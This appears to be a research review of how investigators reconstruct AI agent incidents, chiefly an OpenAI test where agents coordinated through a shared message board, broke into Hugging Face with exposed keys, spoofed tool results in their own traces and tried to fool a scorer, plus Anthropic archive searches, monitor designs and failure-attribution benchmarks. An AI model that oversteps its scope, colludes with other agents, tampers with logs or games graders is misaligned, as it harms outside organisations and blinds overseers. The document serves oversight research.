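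OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face by comparing identifiers. OpenAI's staff had found access keys in files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. Two of them matched keys that Hugging Face had replaced during its own response. This suggested a link but didn't prove it, because the agents had found many of their keys exposed on the public internet, where a stranger could have found them too. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also turned up the same storage account and the network name of a server inside OpenAI. An unrelated attacker would be very unlikely to match on the keys, the account and the server name.

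OpenAI's report does not give the date when Hugging Face first noticed the server name in its own records. Hugging Face may have had this clue pointing to OpenAI for some days without recognising it. The agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues propose would have immediately shown whose agent it was, but an agent that breaks in with stolen keys is very unlikely to present one.

### Warning signs that OpenAI had already seen

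OpenAI's traces go back much further than Hugging Face's log. In ExploitGym, the test at the centre of the incident, an agent must break into a program by using one particular flaw. OpenAI had blocked the agents from the internet and meant to isolate them from each other, but they could all fetch software from the same internal store. Agents discovered that they could also write to this store and began using it as a message board.

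According to Willison's account of the Black Hat talk, this began on 8 May, when an agent with an impossible task found that it could save a file there. But OpenAI's later report mentions a file from 20 April. On 12 May, an agent sent the first message to other agents, asking whether anyone had a document that was missing from its task.

OpenAI's staff saw parts of this well before July:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
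- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert because something was probing machines across the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked the store offline. Responders discovered the next day that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it down, repaired the weakness and restarted security tests on 7 July.

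By the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents in early July did not know about the earlier board or see why it mattered. The people who handled the June alert had found that board and linked their alert to the right test and behaviour, but the people who handled the next alert didn't learn of this. A company can have good traces and link each alert to its runs, and still miss an incident because nobody compares the alerts with each other.

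OpenAI's response on 19 July was also slower than AISI's. The alert came at 12:03 UTC and staff began stopping the test at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In between, agents gained further control of OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets.

OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to act sooner. It says its current monitoring of reasoning text would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI expanded this monitoring after studying the incident, so catching the same incident is an easy test and doesn't show how well the monitoring would detect behaviour that nobody has seen before.

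### Joining the agents' messages to their traces

OpenAI also let outsiders look at the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI, without having seen OpenAI's report.

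They had two main records. One was a copy of the message board, which showed what the agents told each other. Most of its roughly 1.2 million entries were fragments of files that agents had cut into pieces to share. The other was a set of about 1,300 traces, which included the agents' reasoning text and showed what each agent did before and after reading the board.

Agents signed their messages with made-up names, and anyone could post under any name. One agent admitted to impersonating another by accident. To be sure who wrote a message, the investigators therefore had to find the tool call that posted it. They picked 100 messages at random and had an AI model search every trace for the source of each. It found the tool call for 93 of them. For six more it found the agent responsible but not the action, and for one it found nothing.

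Judging from a sample of 100, Wijk and colleagues could probably have matched between about 86% and 97% of all messages to an exact call. They estimate that their traces contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some traces broke off early. In other cases, a test machine had restarted from an earlier state, which erased the latest steps from the trace and from the agent's memory. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it had found messages from itself that it didn't remember sending.

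The traces had another gap. They included approximate start and end times but no times for individual steps, so nobody could tell directly whether an agent had acted before or after a given message. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the rest from those. If entry 40 in a trace took place at 10:00 and entry 60 at 10:10, then entry 50 gets

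10:00 + (50 − 40)/(60 − 40) × 10 minutes = 10:05.

To check the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each one from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours out, in a stretch with few known times. The estimates are accurate enough to reconstruct the general course of the attack, but not always to determine which of two agents acted first.

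### Why the first set of traces misled

The investigators eventually had 1,300 traces, but for the first two visits they had about 285. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of known steps in the break-in. The investigators searched this set for the agents that wrote 15 of the board's messages about Hugging Face, and found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 traces found through a simpler search for any agent that had used the board.

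This changed the findings as well as the totals. The investigators had taken "PHASEONE", a name that came up constantly in the messages, for a stage in some joint project. With the larger set they realised it was an agent. It had taken over the research of an earlier agent with the same task and was sending out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. They also found only then that agents had tampered with their own traces.

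A search for known steps in an attack tends to find the agents that carried out those steps and miss those that organised the work or did research for it, which were important here. OpenAI's second method worked better because it relied on a channel that all the agents shared rather than on a theory of what they had been doing.

### What the operator's traces revealed about motive

Hugging Face could see thousands of actions from what it called a swarm, and OpenAI's internal traces showed how the swarm formed. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in attacking Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

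The two August reports differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI presents the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most agents were trying to understand the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed.

The strongest evidence for this is the order of events. To pass, an agent had to submit a secret code that proved it had broken into its target. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the code for any task. They already had the answers two days before they broke into Hugging Face, so a search for answers can't explain much of what they did next.

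The agents' reasoning text shows why they attacked Hugging Face. They had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would read their traces and fail anyone who had obtained the code by the wrong method. They hoped to find details of the scorer at Hugging Face so that they could fool it. But OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, and the agents could have passed by handing in the codes they had calculated. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own logs, because the mistake that led to the attack appeared only in the agents' messages and reasoning.

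The investigators also had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When it had to choose a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. These labels are weaker evidence because the two motives overlap and the investigators had no time to check the labels in detail. Still, the labels suggest OpenAI's explanation fits a sizeable minority of the agents.

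OpenAI's report gives more detail about what triggered the agents' behavior. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and some of these are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)).

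That is a very strong association, and impossible tasks were probably one of the causes. Part of the difference may come from time, because an agent with an impossible task keeps going after others have solved theirs and stopped, so it has longer to come across the board. OpenAI did find that agents with more room to reason used the board more often. In traces from the research model's training, OpenAI also found that the model had received rewards for cheating and had probed forbidden systems more often as training went on.

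### Did the agents know?

AISI couldn't tell whether its agent understood that it was dealing with real people. In the OpenAI case, agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote that the attack was out of scope but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Across all the traces, between three and six agents considered telling a human, but none did.

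Statements like these are better evidence than silence, because an agent that writes that something is forbidden has at least represented the rule. It is harder to tell whether they give the real reasons for what the agent did next, and later sections cover experiments on that question. The agents' actions give the statements some support, since many agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing while writing that the results would help the others.

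Another problem is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to read the traces. Many traces run to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), and no human could have read them all in six days. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen keys to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

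Wijk and colleagues found no case of the model lying to them, but say they might have missed one. The matches between messages and tool calls deserve more trust than the summaries of what the agents were thinking, because a person can check each match.

### Agents that altered their own traces

Because the agents expected the scorer to read their traces, many tried to change their contents. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 traces, or about 7%, include tool calls with false results. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print the word "REAL", but the result is "SPOOFTEST". The agent had broken out of its isolated workspace and interfered with the software that ran its commands.

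The reliability of a log of tool calls sometimes depends on the model's honesty, because the software that writes the log can only record the result it receives. If an agent takes control of the machine where its commands run, the log can accurately record a false result or contain a command that the machine never executed.

The damage seems to have been small. All the false results the investigators found were obvious tests, and the traces still showed the steps the agents took to prepare them. The agents also tried to delete earlier entries, apparently without success. More skilful alterations would be harder to spot, and Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that they missed some.

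OpenAI's report seems to contradict this, stating that no attempt its staff observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. But Wijk and colleagues found false results in traces that OpenAI had given them. Perhaps OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record, or perhaps its staff had not come across these cases. Neither report resolves the discrepancy. Since Wijk and colleagues quote a specific altered result, the safest assumption is that at least some stored traces were wrong in places.

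An investigator who suspects tampering can compare the trace with a record that someone else keeps. Hugging Face's logs could be used to check actions against Hugging Face, although the agents had gained extensive access to some of its systems too. The message board is a less certain check because agents had administrator control of the system that stored it by 19 July, before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never saw them succeed.

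### Where the reconstruction stops

Some events remain unexplained even with the operator's traces. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut them down, but the traces end there and they don't know what it was. The attack lost momentum after that, and nobody can say how far it would otherwise have gone.

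Other limits came from the terms of the investigation. OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the later attack on its own systems. The outsiders received only one trace from before 7 July. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also say that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about the text.

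AISI, for its part, investigated its own test and published the findings itself. It plans an independent review with METR.

### Incidents that raise no alert

These cases show that people can reconstruct what agents did, even when more than a thousand agents act at once and the evidence is split between two companies. We can't tell from them how often this works, because they include only incidents that set off an alert at organisations that had the money and staff to investigate and were willing to publish.

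For example, suppose agents cause 100 incidents, 10 of them raise an alert, and investigators reconstruct 9 of those. The case reports will show a 90% success rate, even though investigators reconstructed only 9% of all incidents. If the company with the failed investigation doesn't publish its report, the apparent success rate rises to 100%.

At least one of the missing cases is known. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI project used exposed access keys to create files on Hugging Face and set up a small program there to relay their internet traffic. OpenAI staff noticed some forbidden internet access around that time. Hugging Face's July announcement does not mention the episode, and OpenAI described it in August, after the July break-in had given it a reason to look back. OpenAI has found no connection between the two incidents.

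To find more incidents of this sort, someone has to search traces that no alert flagged. AISI has started doing this. It has scanned around 40,000 transcripts from earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

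## Searches of large archives of traces

An investigator who starts from an alert knows roughly when something odd happened and on which machine. Someone looking for misconduct that set off no alert has only the archive, which can contain far more text than people could read. Either the investigator or software has to choose which traces to examine, and this choice limits what the search can find.

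### Anthropic's two searches

In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 traces from hacking tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' real systems. The same outside partner had built all the tests involved. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

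Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it relied on an AI agent for the search. The agent missed a set of traces from other tests with internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling traces to share with METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems in January.

OpenAI had made a similar mistake when it chose the first 285 traces for Wijk and colleagues. Both times, the set to be read left out the relevant traces, so more careful reading wouldn't have helped.

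Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million traces. These included all traces from its red team (staff who probe its models for dangerous abilities), many tests unrelated to hacking, training exercises, and the logs of helper agents that other agents had started. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million traces, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

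### Why the null result depends on the first filter

The search has two stages because looking for an address in text costs far less than having a model review it. If a model's review cost ten cents per trace, reviewing all 481 million traces would cost $48.1 million, while reviewing 9.2 million would cost $920,000.

The drawback is that the reviewing model can't recover harmful traces that the filter missed, although it can discard harmless ones that the filter passed on. If the filter passes 95% of harmful traces and the model recognises 80% of those, the search finds 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of them. If the filter passes only half, the search can find at most half, however accurate the reviewing model is.

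About 472 million traces never reached the reviewer. Looking for signs of internet access is a sensible way to find break-ins at outside organisations, so the null result is fairly good evidence that the archive contained few or no other break-ins of this kind. It is much weaker evidence that other misconduct was rare, because an agent that deleted files on an internal network or faked a test result might never have written down a public address.

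The search found the four known incidents again, which is mildly reassuring. But Anthropic designed the search after learning about them, and a search with only a 50% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four one time in sixteen. If staff also read a random sample of 3,000 unflagged traces and found no incidents, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 contained one, but that would still allow for some 470,000 incidents. A more useful test would be to plant artificial incidents of many kinds in the archive and count how many get through each stage.

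The reviewing model can also make mistakes. Anthropic found that new monitors it tested, which read an agent's reasoning text after a run, would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The agent had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. The archive search did catch that incident, but its reviewer may have missed others for the same reason. One precaution would be to have a second reviewer judge the tool calls without seeing the reasoning text.

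### Looking for known faults and unknown ones

AISI's search of its own archive is smaller. According to iTnews, the roughly 40,000 past transcripts it has scanned contain close to four million messages, or about 100 each. AISI describes the work as an audit for comparable behaviour that may have gone unnoticed. Neither account gives a result, so the scan doesn't yet show whether the earlier tests included such behaviour.

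In October 2025, AISI reported that it had analysed 6,390 test transcripts and found refusals, faulty tools and failures typical of particular models. In July 2026, it reported finding cheating in all of its tests of hacking skill. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also searched its transcripts for cheating. It used language models to review them because there were too many for people to read.

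Misconduct that nobody has thought of is harder to search for than cheating, which staff can describe. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method OpenAI uses, in which a model reads users' responses to detect and diagnose what went wrong. An angry reply is a useful clue because it doesn't depend on anyone having predicted the fault. But the method needs a user who is paying attention, and in Anthropic's incidents Claude worked for 10 to 34 hours without a human saying anything.

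### What the rates mean

An investigator who searches a whole archive can calculate the rate of misconduct across its runs, which case reports do not allow. But that rate depends heavily on which runs are in the archive and on what counts as misconduct.

Anthropic's first scan found three incidents in six of 141,000 runs, or about one run in 23,500. Four of those runs were of the same test and attacked the same company, so they count as one incident. In AISI's July exercise, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12, which is about 1,900 times the rate in Anthropic's scan.

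AISI's and Anthropic's figures aren't comparable enough to show that Claude behaves 1,900 times worse in AISI's tests. AISI ran a single hard exercise with deliberate internet access, and its runs were not independent, while Anthropic's archive covered many tests. AISI also counted less serious conduct, whereas Anthropic counted incidents in which a model had got into somebody else's system. In its attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol signed up with six providers of network services and set up a hostile server that, as iTnews explains, no outside machine would ever have contacted. Both of the actions AISI attributed to the model came from a single run.

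Dividing the seven runs by 481 million lowers the rate to about one in 69 million. In most of the 481 million runs, the agent probably had no opportunity to attack anyone outside, so this rate would be a very poor guide to what an agent does when it has one.

### From a pattern to particular steps

Anthropic knew what sort of event it wanted to find, but often an investigator knows only that an agent's results have got worse. The investigator then needs to find out what the bad runs have in common and where in each run the shared problem occurred. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath et al., 2026) describes a system for doing this, built at the data company Scale AI.

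1. A coordinating model receives a collection of traces and a question, such as why so many runs fail.
2. It sends out several "scouts". Each is a model that reads a small sample of traces and proposes patterns worth testing.
3. The coordinator picks the most promising patterns and gives each to an "investigator", another model. The investigator has a cheaper model answer the same question about every trace, for example whether the agent checked its result in a second way. The answers go into a table with one row per trace.
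4. The investigator compares the answers across groups, such as failed and successful runs, and marks the pattern as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive.

Only confirmed patterns go into the final report. Each comes with a count, a suggested fix and the identifiers of supporting traces, so a reader can open those traces and check the steps.

In the invented case of the altered returns policy, a scout might notice the odd clause in a few approvals. The investigator would then record, for all 10,000 requests, whether the agent had read that clause and whether it approved the refund. The shop's staff made the same comparison with a few dozen traces, but this one covers the whole week.

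Manglik and colleagues give an example from a set of expert-level academic questions. In 112 runs, the agent used Python code and got the answer wrong. In 94 of these (84%), the code ran without an error message but calculated the wrong thing. Agents cross-checked their work in 19 runs, but none noticed the mistake.

The count is useful because an engineer who looked only for error messages would miss most of these failures. But the 19 runs appear to come from those that ended in a wrong answer, so the count doesn't show that cross-checking is useless. An agent that caught its mistake would probably have answered correctly, and its run would not be among the 112.

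### How good are the reports?

In the most informative test of Insights Generator, professional software engineers had 90 minutes to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. Six had a report from Insights Generator, and another six had one from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, working with helper agents. None knew which system had written their report. Manglik and colleagues also ran a test on harder office tasks, with eight engineers per group and a two-hour limit.

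| | Original agent | After the Claude Code report | After the Insights Generator report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet tasks passed | 27.0% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| Harder office tasks passed | 19.4% | 18.4% | 20.5% |

The gap on spreadsheets is large and unlikely to be due to chance differences among the engineers (p = 0.016). On the office tasks, the gap is only two percentage points and narrowly misses the usual significance threshold (p = 0.053). Everyone in a group read the same report, so each experiment compares only two reports. The result would look the same if one system had happened to produce an unusually good report.

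Twelve experts rated individual findings from the two spreadsheet reports without knowing their source, and gave Insights Generator 4.25 out of 5 and Claude Code 4.22. Claude Code scored slightly higher on correctness, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the raters agreed with each other very little. There is decent evidence that Insights Generator's reports help engineers repair an agent, at least on spreadsheets, but much weaker evidence that its findings are more accurate than a competitor's.

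An analysis cost about $44 on average and took 48 minutes on the spreadsheet and academic collections. Traces from the office tasks were much longer. When a coding agent made the repairs on those tasks, analysis capped at $50 a round gave no clear improvement over the original agent. The gain appeared only without a spending limit, at about $174 a round.

These tests concern common faults. Manglik and colleagues did not test whether the system could find a few cases of serious misconduct in a huge archive, and its design is poorly suited to that task because the scouts start from a sample. A scout that read 100 random traces from Anthropic's 141,000 would have about a 0.4% chance of seeing one of the six runs in which Claude attacked a real system. An address filter is cruder but much better for finding such cases because it checks every trace.

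### Comparing failed and successful runs

To compare runs, people also need consistent names for what agents do. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers a set of labels called Act·ONOMY, developed from 565 descriptions of agents' behaviour in research papers. The set divides 10 broad actions, such as planning, reasoning and executing, into 46 narrower actions and then 120 specific ones.

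The software splits a trace into turns and picks out phrases in the reasoning text and the tool calls that indicate a behaviour. A language model then gives each phrase a label at all three levels. Every label stays attached to a quotation, so a reader looking at a chart of a thousand labels can find the original words for any of them.

Gao and colleagues checked the labels on 20 sentences they hadn't used to develop the scheme. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.87 between two of the researchers on the broad actions, and 0.74 between the model and the main human labeller. These are good scores, but the sentences came from papers about agents, and traces are longer and messier.

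They then compared two runs of SWE-agent, which repairs software: one in which it fixed the fault and one in which it failed. In the failed run, it wrote that it would be prudent to test its change, noted that it couldn't run the server this required, and submitted the change anyway. An engineer could respond by, for instance, giving the agent a server or blocking untested submissions.

To see whether the pattern was common, Gao and colleagues labelled 32 runs, half of them successful. The agent recognised that it couldn't check something and then submitted anyway in 4 of the 16 failed runs and 1 of the 16 successful ones. This is weak evidence that the behaviour is linked to failure, because a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if the two were unrelated. The evidence for another difference is stronger. Reflection, in which the agent comments on its own work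 so far, made up 9.5% of the labels in the last three turns of failed runs and 2.8% in successful ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1.2 to 12.2 percentage points.

This association doesn't establish that reflection makes agents fail, because a hard task could cause both. An agent that keeps hitting dead ends has more to comment on. Labelling 32,000 runs would make the percentages more precise without removing this problem. An investigator can reduce it by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task, but they may still differ in ways nobody has labelled. Gao and colleagues say that using the detailed labels for diagnosis needs more validation.

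### From totals to individual records

Companies that offer AI models to the public have a further difficulty, because their staff shouldn't read customers' conversations without a good reason. Anthropic's Clio is a system that lets them study patterns first. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes its four stages:

- A model extracts general features from each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out personal details.
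- Software groups similar conversations into clusters.
- Another model writes a summary of each cluster from a sample of the extracted features.
- A final model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, with 1 for those that contain names or other direct identifiers.

Clio also discards small clusters, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.

*Clio* (2024) includes a case study on using the clusters to find coordinated misuse that nobody could recognise from a single conversation. Anthropic allows its safety staff to search the clusters for likely violations of its rules. Because this may lead them to review individual accounts, the company strictly limits who can use Clio this way.

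For agents that operate a computer, Anthropic also has a model summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries. This can expose a click farm, in which many accounts generate fake clicks on adverts and each request looks harmless by itself. The monitoring model has a list of harms to look for and instructions to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. People then review what it flags. Staff need the same permission to read a summary as to read the original, which is sensible because a summary can still contain a customer's secrets. *CLIOPATRA* is about how private information can leak from Clio's summaries.

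Protecting privacy in this way makes rare misconduct harder to find. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs in total. A safety team that relied on clusters of at least 50 runs would not have seen a cluster of seven.

Only Anthropic can go from a total to the individual conversations behind it. When it let outside researchers study 750,000 conversations, they received categories, counts and descriptions of clusters, but not the conversations themselves, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. An outsider could notice that an unusual kind of request had doubled, but would have to ask Anthropic what had happened in any of those conversations.

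OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents more directly, by having GPT-5.4 read their traces and pass suspicious ones to people. AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* reports that GPT-5.4 reviewed tens of millions of traces in about five months. People looked at the around 1,000 conversations that set off alerts of moderate severity, fewer than one in 10,000. Many of these came from staff who were deliberately testing the monitor. None reached the highest level of severity, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming by a model.

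The monitor flagged every case that OpenAI's employees had reported on their own, as well as others they hadn't. This is encouraging, but employees mostly report what they happen to notice. If they reported 20 cases, and both they and the monitor missed another 40 subtler ones, the monitor would have caught 100% of the reported cases but only a third of all 60. OpenAI could test the monitor more rigorously by having staff hide misconduct in traces as skilfully as they can and counting how much of it the monitor finds.

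### Traces outside the archive

All these methods work only on traces that somebody has kept and included in the search. The results in *Clio* exclude all business customers and everyone who reaches Claude through their own software, which is how many companies run agents. Other traces are missing because a cloud service did not store them, or incomplete because a machine restarted, as happened at OpenAI.

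A larger archive doesn't make up for missing traces if they differ from the rest. An agent that crashes its own machine, for example, is more likely both to have done something unusual and to have left an incomplete trace. The investigator can at least count the missing traces by comparing the archive with a list of runs that someone else keeps, such as the cloud provider's billing records. If the provider billed for 10,000 runs and the archive contains 9,800, the search didn't cover 200 runs.

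## Experiments on finding the step that went wrong and explaining a run

After linking an alert to a run, an investigator still needs to find which of possibly hundreds of steps caused the trouble, and to explain the run to people who won't read the trace. Researchers have tested software for both tasks, mostly on runs in which an agent made an ordinary mistake.

### What counts as the responsible step

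Much of this research uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, put it compactly. Call the run σ, and let f(σ) be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let g(σ, i) be the same run with step i repaired. Step i is responsible if

f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1.

The run failed, but it would have succeeded if the agent had got that one step right. Zhang and colleagues keep everything before the repaired step unchanged and let the later steps change in response.

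Suppose a user asks an agent to move 100 photos from a laptop to an external drive. The run takes four steps and loses 40 photos.

| Step | What the agent did | Repair | f after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counted the photos on the laptop: 100 | None needed | 0 |
| 2 | Copied them to drive A, which had room for only 60 | Copy them to drive B, which has room for all | 1 |
| 3 | Deleted the photos from the laptop | Count the copies before deleting anything | 1 |
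| 4 | Told the user that all 100 had moved | Admit that 40 are missing | 0 |

Steps 2 and 3 both meet the definition. The agent lost the photos only because it made both mistakes, so correcting either one would have saved them.

Zhang and colleagues break such ties by choosing the earliest step, here step 2. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, look for the first action that makes the goal impossible to achieve. That would be step 3, because the laptop still held every photo until then. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, judge each step on what the agent knew at the time, so they might excuse step 2 if the agent had no sign that the drive was too small. A program's answer could therefore count as correct on one benchmark and wrong on another.

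Some failed runs have no step that caused the failure. Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failed runs by customer service agents for an airline and a shop. The agent did something that made the goal impossible to reach in only 66 of them (11%). In the rest, it gave up while it could still have succeeded.

The definition also depends on what counts as success. In the invented run-7731, the agent got around a refund limit by splitting a $380 refund into two payments. If success means the customer receives $380, then f(σ) = 1 and no step is responsible. If success also requires a supervisor's approval, the run failed. Wang and colleagues call the definition "quite limited", partly because an agent can complete a task and still do something wrong along the way. They add that the problem may start before the run, in the agent's instructions.

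### The first benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues created a benchmark called Who&When from the logs of 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled each system for one research question, except for Magentic-One, which people designed by hand. Three experts labelled 184 failures with the agent and step responsible. This took 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels, which they settled by discussion.

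The researchers had GPT-4o look for the mistake in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. They measured how often it named the right agent and how often it named the right step. Naming the agent is easier because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, one agent may act many times in a run, and picking any of its steps identifies the right agent.

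The table averages the results over both types of system, and over tests with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving the log | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Zhang and colleagues' main results are 53.5% accuracy at naming the agent at fault and 14.2% at naming the step that went wrong, but these figures come from different methods. The method that was best at naming the agent did worse than chance at naming the step. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to 0% accuracy at naming the step.

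Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, labelled every error they could find in each trace instead of choosing a single error to blame. Their benchmark has 148 traces of agents answering research questions or repairing software, with 841 errors, or between five and six per trace. A model has to give each error's location and type, such as a formatting error or a misread tool result. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right only 11% of the time.

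Some of that low score may come from the labels. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) found that TRAIL's annotators sometimes attached an error to a tool call and sometimes attached a related error to the model's text. The benchmark also has separate categories for deviating from the task and for failing to perform it, which are hard to tell apart. A model could therefore find a real error but get no credit because its location or category differs from the label.

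### Scores in 2026

Scores have since risen a lot. *BLADE* (2026) reports 66.8% accuracy in identifying the agent at fault and 57.6% in identifying the step, averaged over five sets of failures, some natural and some planted. In the same comparison, a model given the whole log identified the right step 52.0% of the time. That method scored 8.7% in 2025, but on different failures, so better models probably explain only part of the rise.

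*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a filter that narrows the log to likely steps before another program picks the agent and step at fault. The best combination of filter and program identified the right agent 72.3% of the time and the right step 50.0% of the time. The filter helped all six programs the researchers tried it with.

Finding roughly the right step is often enough for a person who will read the trace anyway. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a program came within five steps of the labelled step 72.8% of the time, so an investigator with a 100-step trace would usually have only 11 steps to read. The researchers also asked a model the same question 40 times and took the most common answer. This used slightly more text than their program but found the exact step only 29.6% of the time, so the program's advantage doesn't come just from more computing.

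Programs' scores on TRAIL have improved too. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tested a program that investigates each trace over several sessions. On the research questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, its score for getting both the location and type of an error right was 19 percentage points higher than the best competitor's, but it cost two to three times as much.

Finding the first mistake in a long run by a single agent is still hard. Rahman and colleagues had people label the first mistake in runs of up to 200 steps, then asked six leading models to find it. The best accuracy was 26.8% on software repair and 32.3% on computer use, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. The six included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, so newer models may do better. But size alone didn't seem to help, because a 4-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on such labels did better than all six.

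One mistake tends to lead to another, which is part of the difficulty. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the one before it was wrong. Invalid actions, such as malformed commands, were the most common mistakes, but most of them resulted from an earlier error in reasoning or planning.

### Asking the agents that took part

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) asks the agents in a failed run who was at fault. Each agent reviews its own part in the run and notes anything odd about the others. The agents then read each other's reviews, question each other and vote in private. The result identifies the faulty agent, or another faulty component such as a sensor, but not the step that went wrong.

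They tested this on 121 failures from Who&When and on faults they planted in two simulated organisations, a children's rehabilitation clinic and a trading firm with twelve agents. They also took the vote at earlier stages to see which parts of the procedure helped. The table gives the accuracy of the agents and of a single outside model that read the whole log, both using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| | Outside model | Vote after own review | Vote after reading all reviews | Vote after questioning |
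|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 30.6% | 55.4% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Rehabilitation clinic | 17.3% | 63.3% | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| Trading firm | 53.9% | 85.3% | 36.3% | 66.7% |

Having the agents question each other was the most resource-intensive part of the procedure. On Who&When, it gave no benefit over having them vote independently, and in the other two tests it made them much less accurate. Independent votes beat the outside model in all nine combinations of three models and three tests, and the difference was statistically significant in eight.

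In the trading firm, discussion made the agents' votes less accurate. The firm's data feed included financial results from after the simulated date, which was odd but harmless. When the agents voted independently, their combined vote usually identified the planted fault. After reading that others had noticed the odd results, many agents added the analyst who had used those results to their list of suspects. The analyst then received at least as many votes as the real culprit.

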